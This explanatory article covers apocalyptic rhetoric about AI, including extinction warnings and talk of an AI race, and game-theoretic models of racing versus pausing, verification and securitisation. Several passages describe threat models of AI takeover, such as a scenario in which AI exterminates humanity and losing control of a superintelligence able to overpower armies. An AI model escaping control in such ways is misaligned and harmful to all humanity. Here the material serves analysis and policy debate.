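# Apocalyptic rhetoric about AI and its effects on polarisation and cooperation

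## What apocalyptic rhetoric about AI is and who uses it

Apocalyptic rhetoric about artificial intelligence (AI) is talk that presents AI as soon leading to an irreversible outcome for humanity, either ruin or total victory. It takes two main forms. An extinction warning is a statement that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Race talk presents AI development as a contest with one decisive winner, usually a country or a company. Scientists, politicians, campaigners and some leaders of AI companies use both.

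Nearly all apocalyptic rhetoric about AI uses two other terms. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. People who use this rhetoric usually expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help build its successors faster.

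Whether or not its warnings are correct, apocalyptic rhetoric about AI could affect the people who hear it, and the developers and governments who use it, in two opposite ways. It could make people more hostile to one another, or it could move them to protect themselves together.

### One forecast, two instructions

The best-known extinction warning is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published in 2023. The sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. The usual example of rhetoric about an AI race is *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he writes that "the free world must prevail over the authoritarian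 powers in this race."

In the first sentence, the whole human species is at risk. No country appears as the enemy, and the comparison with pandemics suggests that everyone should work together to contain the danger. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures*, a South Korean newspaper report on a later warning, makes the same point in its heading, "The Greatest Threat Is Not Companies or Nations, but AI". In Aschenbrenner's sentence, an alliance of democracies risks losing its freedom, the enemy is the Chinese Communist Party, and the reader should help the United States stay ahead, which in practice means building power plants for computing clusters and guarding laboratories against theft.

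The two instructions reflect a disagreement about whether superhuman AI can be controlled. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, holds that if anyone builds superhuman AI in anything like present conditions, "literally everyone on Earth will die". On that view, it makes no difference who builds it first. Aschenbrenner thinks the risk of losing control is real but "manageable", so whoever builds it first could gain what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals permanently.

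The two forms can also appear in one argument. Aschenbrenner wants a long American lead partly so that American developers can slow down for safety work at the critical moment. He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because he thinks governments that saw AI as powerful enough to fear would also believe that falling a few months behind meant permanent defeat, so they would race. Much of the dispute about apocalyptic rhetoric depends on whether he is right about this. If he is, every extinction warning that persuades governments also encourages them to race, whatever its author intended.

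### The documents

Six texts come up again and again in the public argument.

- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If they would not, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures.
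- 30 May 2023: the *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the Center for AI Safety called them "a historic coalition".
- 4 June 2024: *Situational Awareness*. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions in need of much more scrutiny.
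- 3 April 2025: "AI 2027", a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It has two endings. In "Race", AI exterminates humanity after officials press on for fear of losing to China; in "Slowdown", safety rules lead to a benevolent superintelligence.
- 16 September 2025: *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The title is the thesis.
- 22 October 2025: the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signers call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to stay in force until most scientists agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public firmly supports building it. The count of signatures later passed 71,000.

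In 2023 the campaigners warning of extinction called for a six-month pause, then for treating the risk as a "priority", with no policy attached. By late 2025 they wanted an open-ended ban. Three heads of leading AI companies signed the 2023 "priority" statement. The institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* listed prominent supporters of the ban, including researchers from those companies but none of the three heads. Signing the earlier statement is weak evidence that a company head would accept a ban, because a company can endorse a priority and carry on as before, while a ban would end its main project.

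Both statements had signatories from China and the United States, which talk of an AI race presents as rivals. Those who signed in 2023 included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and an American congressman.

### Why scholars of religion call this talk apocalyptic

Scholars of religion applied the word "apocalyptic" to AI long before these documents appeared, at first to describe promises about the technology. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) compared popular books on robotics with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the age. He found three elements in both: alienation in the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and human beings remade in purified bodies so that they can live there. The writers he had in mind, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, expected people to upload their minds into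 machines.

Warnings about AI fit this pattern less well than promises do. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, point out that an apocalypse is properly a written account of divine revelation, and that the word means the end of the world only in popular use. An excerpt in ThePrint from the book *Futures of Artificial Intelligence* separates apocalyptic stories from "eschatological" ones, which are concerned with last things. In eschatological stories the world ends and nothing better follows, so they lack the redemption that apocalyptic believers wait for. By this distinction, the warning that "everyone dies" is eschatological. Talk of an AI race is closer to the ancient model, because it has a final struggle and a victor who orders the world afterwards.

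Both forms share with that model an imminent end, a small number of people who see it coming, and a transformed world. All three appear in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the last chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence before 2030, thinks "perhaps a few hundred people in the world" understand what is about to happen, and foresees a "new world order" by the end of the 2030s. Singler and Watts (2024), in *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, add that AGI always seems to lie in the future, so its pursuit resembles a millenarian project, one that awaits a total change in the order of things.

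The most detailed recent reading of this rhetoric, Ruby Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026), sets out six stages: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when survival is uncertain, a rescue and a utopia. Talk about AI includes all six. Mass unemployment is the time of trials, for example, and the rescuer is the researcher who works out how to give AI human values. Thelot describes prophecy as a call to prepare, which is a reason to expect those who believe it to act. Thelot also says that stories of the end sort people into the saved and the lost, which is a reason to expect contempt.

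Thelot goes further and infers from the likeness that the warnings should matter less to policy. That does not follow. A likeness between two stories is a fact about the stories, and how dangerous AI is depends on machines and the people who run them. In *Engineering Prophecies*, Geraci is more careful. The parallel does "call into question" the promised future, Geraci argues, since no apocalyptic vision has yet come true, but Moravec and Kurzweil at least reason from measurable trends in hardware and software, which is better ground than a vision in the night. (The failed-prophecy argument has a further weakness when the prophecy is extinction: nobody would be left to record a success.)

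The religious pattern in apocalyptic rhetoric about AI cannot be used to gauge the danger, because the pattern has hardly changed since 2018 while the evidence about the technology has changed a great deal. In 2018, Geraci's example of current AI was the Google software that suggests short replies to emails. By late 2025, the political scientist Jon Lindsay was describing developers at Anthropic who used the company's model Claude to help write software for its next versions. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) still put the chance of AGI by 2041 at approximately zero, but progress over the following year made that estimate much harder to defend.

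### The camps and their names for one another

People who warn of extinction mostly describe their field as AI safety. Their opponents call them "doomers", meaning people who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "decels" (decelerationists), meaning people who want to slow it down. "Decel" comes from the accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible and often use the tag "e/acc", for effective accelerationism.

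National-security hawks accept that superintelligence is near and dangerous and conclude that their own country must have it first. Aschenbrenner, one of them, calls the position "AGI Realism" and criticises both other groups. He describes the doomers' thinking as "ossified" and their proposals as "naive and unworkable", and he calls the e/accs "dilettantes".

A fourth camp cares most about harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions in policing and hiring, and regards talk of superintelligence as a distraction or a sales pitch. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses institutes that study extinction risk of helping the AI industry spread speculation while neglecting well-documented calamities. According to Religion News Service, the writer Adam Becker thinks that people who predict destruction by superintelligence serve the same interests as people who promise salvation from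 it. Some in this camp refer to those they oppose collectively as TESCREAL, an acronym formed from transhumanism, effective altruism, longtermism and four other movements.

Lindsay gives the most concrete version of the argument that rhetoric about AI serves the speaker's interests. AI companies gain when regulation burdens smaller competitors, and defence contractors gain when officials fear a Chinese or Russian victory, so both utopian and apocalyptic claims help to sell products and policies. This is a good reason to check who is speaking, though a motive to exaggerate does not make a claim false. The argument also explains much less about Hinton or Yudkowsky, who have no such product to sell.

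The camps overlap. In the pause letter, the Future of Life Institute worried about propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control. The letter's first footnote cites both *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a founding text of the present-harms camp, and *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the extinction-risk camp. The researchers who wrote *Stochastic Parrots* still rejected the letter. The dispute has also taken on religious terms. According to Lindsay, the investor Peter Thiel, who warns that fear of AI could lead to a global tyranny of regulators, has named Yudkowsky as a candidate for the Antichrist. Beth Singler, an anthropologist who studies religion and AI, says in Farsight's *Deus in Machina* that there is "slippage" over whether Thiel means the literal Antichrist or a metaphor.

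### Two kinds of polarisation, three kinds of cooperation

Issue polarisation means that opinions on a question move apart into opposed groups. Affective polarisation means that groups increasingly dislike and distrust each other, however close or far apart their opinions are. Campaigners who want nearly the same law can despise each other, and two engineers can remain friends despite disagreeing completely about a ban on superintelligence.

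Aschenbrenner describes the AI debate as "polarized between two fundamentally unserious rallying cries", a phrase that both reports a gap in opinion and expresses scorn for everyone on either side of it. This is also the view of just one participant, from San Francisco. The October 2025 statement suggests a different pattern, since its signers included both Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. They could agree on this one issue without their parties liking each other. But signers select themselves, and a list of famous names cannot show how the public is divided.

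Cooperation also takes different forms. Laboratories can cooperate, for instance by sharing safety protocols, as the pause letter proposed, or by agreeing to limit the pace of training. States can cooperate through treaties, inspections or routinely warning each other about accidents. Camps can cooperate by backing the same measure, even if they disagree about nearly everything else.

Progress on one of these can set back another. A government that merges its country's laboratories into a single national project ends the rivalry between them but may intensify its rivalry with another state. Aschenbrenner's plan involves extensive cooperation, but only within an alliance of democracies and against an opponent. A finding that apocalyptic talk "brings people together" is therefore incomplete if it leaves out which people unite and against whom.

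### Hostility or protection

The first hypothesis is that apocalyptic rhetoric creates hostility. If a rival's victory would be final, almost any risk taken to prevent it looks reasonable, including cutting corners on safety. Scholars of international relations call the political side of this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Something similar could happen between camps. Someone who believes the other side is gambling with every human life, or blocking the cure for all disease, has little reason to see a compromise as decent.

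The second hypothesis is that apocalyptic rhetoric motivates protection. A danger that would kill everyone gives enemies a common interest, and naming it may help them to act on that interest. The Center for AI Safety said that one purpose of its statement was to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the worst risks seriously. Experts can share a worry without its being common knowledge, because each may keep quiet, supposing that colleagues would think it foolish. Once they have all signed in public, each knows that the others share the worry and know that it is shared, so speaking up is easier. International relations scholars use the term "macrosecuritisation" for securitisation in which the thing to be saved is bigger than a state, in this case the whole of humanity.

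Both hypotheses could hold at once. Extinction warnings might build support for protective measures while talk of an AI race fuels competition, or the same warning might lead voters to support regulation and a defence ministry to spend more. The protective effect also seems likely to depend on efficacy, the belief that a protective action exists, works and is within one's power. Warnings that only predict doom don't offer people such an action.

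The effects of apocalyptic warnings about AI don't depend directly on whether the warnings are true. Aschenbrenner expects China to become a formidable competitor once its rulers recognise the importance of AGI. Even if he is right that a decisive lead in superintelligence is possible, his essay is on the open internet and could help alert them, bringing on the race it describes. The pause letter's signers also asked for outside audits, liability for harm and ways to tell synthetic media from real. Laws of that kind could protect people from fraud and faulty products even if AI never threatens anyone's survival.

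The overall effect of an apocalyptic warning about AI depends partly on whether the warning is true. Delaying AI development by a year is well worth it if the delay prevents a catastrophe, but if there was no catastrophe to prevent, the delay has made patients wait longer for whatever medicines AI would have helped to find. Evidence that a message made two rivals cooperate therefore doesn't show whether they were right to do so.

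## Formal models: when fear of catastrophe stops a race and when fear of losing drives it

Aschenbrenner expects governments that fear AI to race towards it. Whether they will is a question about incentives that can be studied with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The answer depends on which of two games the governments are in.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. In an assurance game, sometimes called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if it trusts the other to show restraint too. Fear can produce a race in either game, but trust stops the race only in an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a state that knows its rival will pause still gains by racing. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post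 on the forum LessWrong, sums up the popular case for racing as "if we don't build it, then they will" and points out that this case assumes a prisoner's dilemma.

These models can show which beliefs matter and how far those beliefs would have to shift to turn a race into a pause, but they cannot show how a speech affects a minister's beliefs.

### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the model that much of the later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a ceiling, μ, then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins, so choosing more safety lowers a team's chance of winning. The probability that the winner's AI avoids disaster equals the winner's safety level.

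A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and his co-authors then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by departing alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each of n teams sets its safety level at μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Safety therefore falls as enmity or the number of teams rises. It increases with μ, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

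| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

As expected, more enmity between teams makes the race more dangerous. More knowledge can do so too, which Armstrong and colleagues call "the curse of too much information". A leader who knows a rival is close behind has to give up safety to stay in front, while a leader who knows the gap is wide can be careful. Averaged over all possible gaps, the danger is greater than if the teams didn't know the gap. But when enmity is low and skill counts for little, it can be safer for every team to know all the teams' capabilities than to know only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot, since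 the winner is then more likely to be a strong team with no need to give up safety.

Race talk could make both problems worse. It encourages enmity, and it often includes a claim that the rival is only months behind, which is the sort of knowledge that makes a leader cut corners. This model has no variable that extinction warnings could change. Disaster always counts as 0, and e sets the value of losing, which can be as bad as disaster but no worse. A warning therefore can't make disaster worse than the worst defeat. The paper mentions teams that hate each other enough to prefer disaster to a rival's triumph, but leaves them out. Such teams may not be far-fetched. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials in an AI race might reason like Cold Warriors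 who thought it better to be dead than Red.

### When catastrophe can be worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that restriction. Its players are two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each either races or pauses. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A pausing state moves more slowly but can still win, and its win carries no such risk. A pause in this model is therefore closer to slow and careful development than to a permanent ban.

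Four quantities decide what the states do:

- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W, so W does the same job as enmity in the 2013 model.
- The cost of lost control, C, falls on both states. C is measured against the value of a safe win, and it can be greater than 1.
- The capability gap is the frontrunner's lead in computing power, research and wealth.
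- Technological uncertainty, σ, is described in the paper as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. In the formulas somebody always wins, and σ behaves more like luck: the higher it is, the less a lead or a sprint helps.

For each state there is one value of C above which it would pause if its rival paused, and another above which it would pause even if its rival raced. Combining the two states' values produces four "worlds":

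- In harmony, both pause, because victory isn't worth the risk.
- In preemption, both race, even if both expect ruin. This is most likely when the states are nearly level, and it includes the prisoner's dilemma.
- In trust, both would pause if each expected the other to, and both would race if not. This is the assurance game.
- In subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, hoping to overtake.

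A state will match a rival's pause if C is at least (W/0.15) × g × q − 1, where q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause and g measures how much a sprint helps (it equals 1 − exp(−0.15/σ)). For two equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, this threshold is about 1.6. The states are in preemption when C is below 1.6, in trust when it is between 1.6 and about 8.9, and in harmony when it is higher. Reducing W to 0.7 lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a sprint then helps less.

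Extinction warnings raise perceived C, which pushes states towards a pause, while race talk raises perceived W, which pushes them back towards a race. Roussel and colleagues accept that states act on perceived C rather than its true value, and argue that perceived C is rising. They cite the pause letter, the *Statement on AI Risk*, opinion polls and the first government summit on AI safety, and conclude that a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than most people assume. They acknowledge that this conclusion holds only if the other quantities stay constant, but they don't measure whether perceived W has been rising too. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. The affiliation matters more for their reading of the trend than for their algebra, which anyone can check.

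### A worked illustration

A simpler example makes the opposing forces easier to see. It is an illustration, not Roussel and colleagues' model. Two equal states race or pause. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W. If either state races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe, which costs both states C. A state that races alone always wins the contest, and otherwise the odds are even. Each state's average payoffs are then:

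| What the state and its rival do | W = 1, C = 1 | W = 1, C = 4 | W = 0.5, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| It races alone | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Both race | 0.275 | −0.175 | 0.038 |
| It pauses alone | −0.150 | −0.600 | −0.175 |

When W and C are both 1, racing alone has an expected value of 0.70 (an 85% chance of gaining 1 minus a 15% chance of losing 1), while a mutual pause is worth only 0.50. Racing is also better if the rival races, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, and even a side that trusts its rival to pause does better by racing.

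If an extinction warning convinces both governments that catastrophe would be four times as bad as victory would be good, the race becomes an assurance game, in which each state would rather pause if the other does. Racing alone yields 0.25, less than the 0.50 from a mutual pause. But a state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.60, compared with −0.175 if it races too. Pausing therefore gains 0.25 if the rival pauses and loses 0.425 if it doesn't, so a state should pause only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to do the same, which still requires a good deal of trust.

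If the governments also come to believe that the loser would get half as much as the winner, W falls to 0.5 and the required trust drops to 30%. Reducing fear of defeat can therefore lower the required trust as much as increasing fear of extinction. In this example, the required trust depends only on the ratio of 1 + C to W, so halving W has the same effect as doubling 1 + C.

The two kinds of rhetoric can also cancel out. When W is 0.5 and C is 1.5, the required trust is again 63%. Suppose an essay then persuades both governments that catastrophe would be much worse than they had thought, which raises C to 4, and that the winner would take everything, which raises W to 1. The required trust is still 63%, so both governments are more frightened but no more willing to pause.

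However large C becomes, a state is never better off pausing against a rival that is certain to race, because the 15% risk is the same either way. An extinction warning can make a state stop only if that state thinks its rival might stop too. In Roussel and colleagues' model, by contrast, a pausing state has some chance of beating a reckless one and so preventing the catastrophe.

Warnings may also change the estimated probability of catastrophe, which the example sets at 15%. If C stays at 1 but governments come to believe the risk is 30%, the expected payoff from racing alone is 0.40, and the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

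### Why belief in a decisive win might favour restraint

So far W and C have varied independently, but Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that they can't. They accept the two premises behind the case for racing and work out what else these imply. The premises are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival.

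One implication is a risk of war, because a state that saw its rival about to gain permanent dominance would have reason to sabotage or bomb the rival's data centres first. The leader could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence would do, didn't know how close the leader was to building it, or expected to win themselves. Katzke and Futerman find none of these reassuring. Rivals who don't understand the technology aren't racing to build it, so there is no need to beat them. A project of that size would be very hard to hide. Rivals who expect to win must be close behind, which leaves the leader no spare time for safety.

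Loss of control also becomes more dangerous, because a system that could overpower any army would threaten the state that built it. A decisive advantage requires a very sudden jump in ability, since rivals could keep up with a gradual one. A sudden jump also leaves the least time to develop ways of controlling the system. Even if the system stays under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as their country had over its rivals. That concentration of power could end American democracy, which winning the race was meant to protect.

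If this is right, race talk implies a warning of extinction, but many listeners won't follow the argument that far. An official can notice the prize and miss the danger, and Aschenbrenner, who considered both, judged the danger manageable. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. In their example, American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they will go ahead.

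*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also argues that racing is against a state's interest, but partly on the grounds that W is lower. A leader may need a large lead to dominate its rivals, and a rival can steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. If AI begins to improve itself very quickly, the lead could widen, but the leader is also more likely to lose control, in which case no country has the advantage.

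They present the argument as a series of payoff tables. In the first, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back while the other races, which is a prisoner's dilemma. The risks of a race, including nuclear instability and less time for safety research, then lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1. Doubts about decisive advantage lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. Finally, the benefits of cooperation and deterrence raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which produces an assurance game.

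The argument depends mostly on its last step, which assumes that cooperation can deliver substantial benefits. That assumption is close to what sceptics deny. Without it, racing is as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a stronger argument that racing can be self-fulfilling. A state that races gives its rival a reason to race, so it can't treat the rival's behaviour as fixed. They decline to say what a state should do if its rival were certain to race regardless.

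How much trust an assurance game requires depends on its payoffs. Katzke and Futerman's sample payoffs are 10 each for mutual restraint, 2 for a lone racer, 1 each for mutual racing and 0 for a lone abstainer. With those numbers, a state should hold back if its rival is at least 11% likely to do so. The threshold is 33% in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, although they warn readers to rely only on the order of their payoffs. In the worked illustration above, it is 63% or 30%. Weak assurances might be enough to make a government 11% confident, but it would probably want inspectors before it was 63% confident.

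### Verification and the laggard

Opponents of a pause can accept that the AI race is an assurance game and still argue that the competitors will never trust each other enough to stop. In their view, if nobody can verify a pause, someone will cheat, and whoever is behind has the most to gain from cheating.

Roussel and colleagues' formulas partly support this. In one case, the frontrunner has a 95% chance of winning if both states pause, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Secretly racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 5% to about 19%, and it will race unless C is above 3.9. The frontrunner pauses in any case, because its lead is so large that it gains little by gambling. An extinction warning that both states took seriously could stop the laggard, but a moderate warning would restrain only the frontrunner, which was already being careful.

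A stronger version of the objection is that there is no assurance game at all. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), each state's security is its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, so a state that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both states cut safety to the minimum. But this formula has no term for catastrophe. The justification is that defeat is an immediate danger and loss of control a future one. People who warn of extinction within a few years dispute that premise.

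Katzke and Futerman reply that verification only has to make each side confident enough, so it doesn't have to be perfect. They expect any superintelligence project to need huge data centres that satellites could see, and they think inspectors could check for such a project without learning much about a country's other uses of AI. But they also describe a trade-off, borrowed from work on arms control, in which too little access leaves a state unsure whether its rival is complying, while too much reveals the rival's military secrets. The "curse of too much information" suggests another risk, since an inspector who confirms that a rival has paused may also find out how close the rival is to superintelligence.

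The speed of detection matters more than certainty. In the model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a state that breaks an agreement has roughly an even chance of winning the resulting race if its rival notices quickly, and a much better chance if the rival notices late. Suppose a state values victory at twice the current balance of power, and losing at nothing. If detection is quick, cheating is worth no more than compliance, even before the state allows for the risk of catastrophe. If late detection raises the chance of winning to 90%, cheating is worth 1.44 times as much as compliance, even with a 20% risk of catastrophe.

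In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) models how long a verified pause could last. The follower starts six months behind and learns much of what it knows from the leader. That learning slows as the gap closes, so the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, which shortens the time a secret project would need to catch up. After 24 months of pause, it would need less than six months. As the leader's time to respond shrinks, deterring cheating takes more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth.

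In the main example, the pause ends after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8 months, but if the cost doubles, no agreement is worth making. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months and would need about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

Gan takes several key inputs from the AI Futures Project's scenarios and assumes the value that each country places on the outcomes, so the months in the model are not forecasts. The more robust result is that a long pause is harder to police than a short one, because stocks of chips keep growing. Rendall and colleagues, who oppose racing, add that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Unless monitoring keeps improving, the objection that compliance is hard to verify is therefore stronger against an open-ended prohibition,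 like the one in the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, than against a pause of a year or two with inspections. Such a pause could still give researchers more time to work on safety.

### What the models assume

Nearly all the payoffs in these models are assumptions. Roussel and colleagues defend their 15% risk by citing surveys of AI researchers, but they note that typical forecasts of extinction are around 5%. In the worked illustration with W at 1, a 15% risk ends the prisoner's dilemma once C exceeds 2.3, while a 5% risk would require C to exceed 9. No one has measured the values any government assigns to C or W, and a model with freely chosen payoffs can produce either game.

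*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), by economists at the research organisation RAND, is less numerical and reaches a more guarded result. It compares the advantage of being first with the perceived risks of hurrying. Countries tend to accelerate when the advantage is larger, and may still do so when the risks are larger, although cooperation then becomes more stable. Abraham, Kavner and Moon expect incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate on the basis of "common knowledge" of the risks. The Center for AI Safety hoped its statement would create such knowledge among experts. A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), similarly finds that adding cumulative existential and systemic risks could create conditions for cooperation.

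The models that support restraint are not all independent of one another, because Leonard Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

Most of the models also treat each country as a single rational player, but countries contain ministries, parties and companies with their own aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president facing an election every four years may prefer short-term gains to the country's long-term interest. A company that profits from a race can lobby for one even if the country would be better off without it. Laboratory games study how people choose when they face such dilemmas in person.

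A choice between racing and pausing leaves out the danger that a state might start a war to stop a rival from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues suggest that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction will underestimate the risk of losing control, but will also be less likely to start such a war. Rhetoric that persuades them to take superintelligence seriously could make them more willing both to negotiate and to attack.

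Finally, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, and Roussel and colleagues use one value of C for both. Rhetoric is unlikely to affect two governments equally. In the worked illustration, where W is 1, suppose a warning raises C to 4 for one state while the other still puts it at 1. The unconvinced state races whatever the other does, so the convinced state, knowing this, does best to race as well.

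## Comparisons with earlier threats to humanity

Game theory can't show whether a speech will make a government more afraid of catastrophe or of defeat, so scholars of international relations have studied how governments responded to past warnings that humanity might not survive. Much of the evidence concerns nuclear weapons.

### Securitisation and macrosecuritisation

Much of this work uses the theory of securitisation, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In this theory, a speaker with some authority claims that an issue threatens the survival of something valuable (the "referent object"), usually a state. The speaker asks for extraordinary measures that people would not tolerate in normal politics, such as secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial. The issue becomes a matter of security when an audience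 accepts the claim. The audience may be a parliament, the voters or a handful of generals, depending on whose consent the measures need. If the audience rejects the claim, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move", a term that *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies to claims about AGI.

Under the theory, threats can be real, but the size of a danger doesn't settle how governments treat it. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year and are still handled by transport ministries, while terrorism kills far fewer and has led governments to hold suspects without trial. Once an issue is treated as a matter of survival, ordinary bargaining over it gets much harder. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that framing AI as a security issue turns policy choices with several reasonable answers into yes-or-no questions of national survival.

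*Situational Awareness* contains all the elements a speaker can supply: an author who had worked at OpenAI, a threat to the United States and its allies, and a call for a secret government project. The *Statement on AI Risk* names a threat but doesn't call for an extraordinary measure, while the October 2025 statement calls for one.

Even a persuaded audience may not do what the speaker wanted. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) finds that officials in the United States, the European Union and China all describe AI as a threat but translate this into different policies. Chinese officials, for example, treat such threats as challenges to social stability and national development.

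Buzan and Wæver later extended the theory to macrosecuritisation, in which the thing to be saved is larger than a state but need not be all of humanity. In the Cold War, each side claimed to be defending a whole way of life. Aschenbrenner's "free world" is similar, and its enemies are human. When the thing to be saved is humanity, the danger can be the technology itself. But no government has the authority to act for the whole species, so the great powers are the audience that matters.

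### Ten warnings and what states did about them

In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*, the Canadian international relations scholar Nathan Sears examined why states so often fail to act on dangers that could destroy everyone. He defended the thesis in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023).

His definition of failure indicates what he counted as a case. Somebody with a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy describes an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action. The attempt fails if states don't respond strongly enough to reduce or neutralise the danger. Sears surveyed ten attempts, of which four had at least some success:

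- Biological weapons: a convention of 1972 bans them, although it provides for no inspectors and the Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme going.
- The spread of nuclear weapons: under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries have promised not to build them, while five kept theirs.
- Nuclear winter: scientists warned in the 1980s that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet, and both superpowers later cut their arsenals.
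- The ozone hole: the Montreal Protocol of 1987 committed states to cutting the gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

The other six were international control of atomic energy in the 1940s, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, global warming, the more recent "climate emergency", the loss of biodiversity, and AI.

Sears found that the great powers faced two competing narratives. One held that humanity was in danger and states must restrain themselves together, and the other that the nation was in danger and must become stronger than its rivals. Attempts to protect humanity failed when the national narrative prevailed or, as he wrote in the abstract reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, when fear of "the Other" outweighed fear of the existential threat. He thought three things decided which narrative prevailed: how stable the balance of power was, which domestic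 groups had the influence to define security for the state, and what leaders personally believed about the threats.

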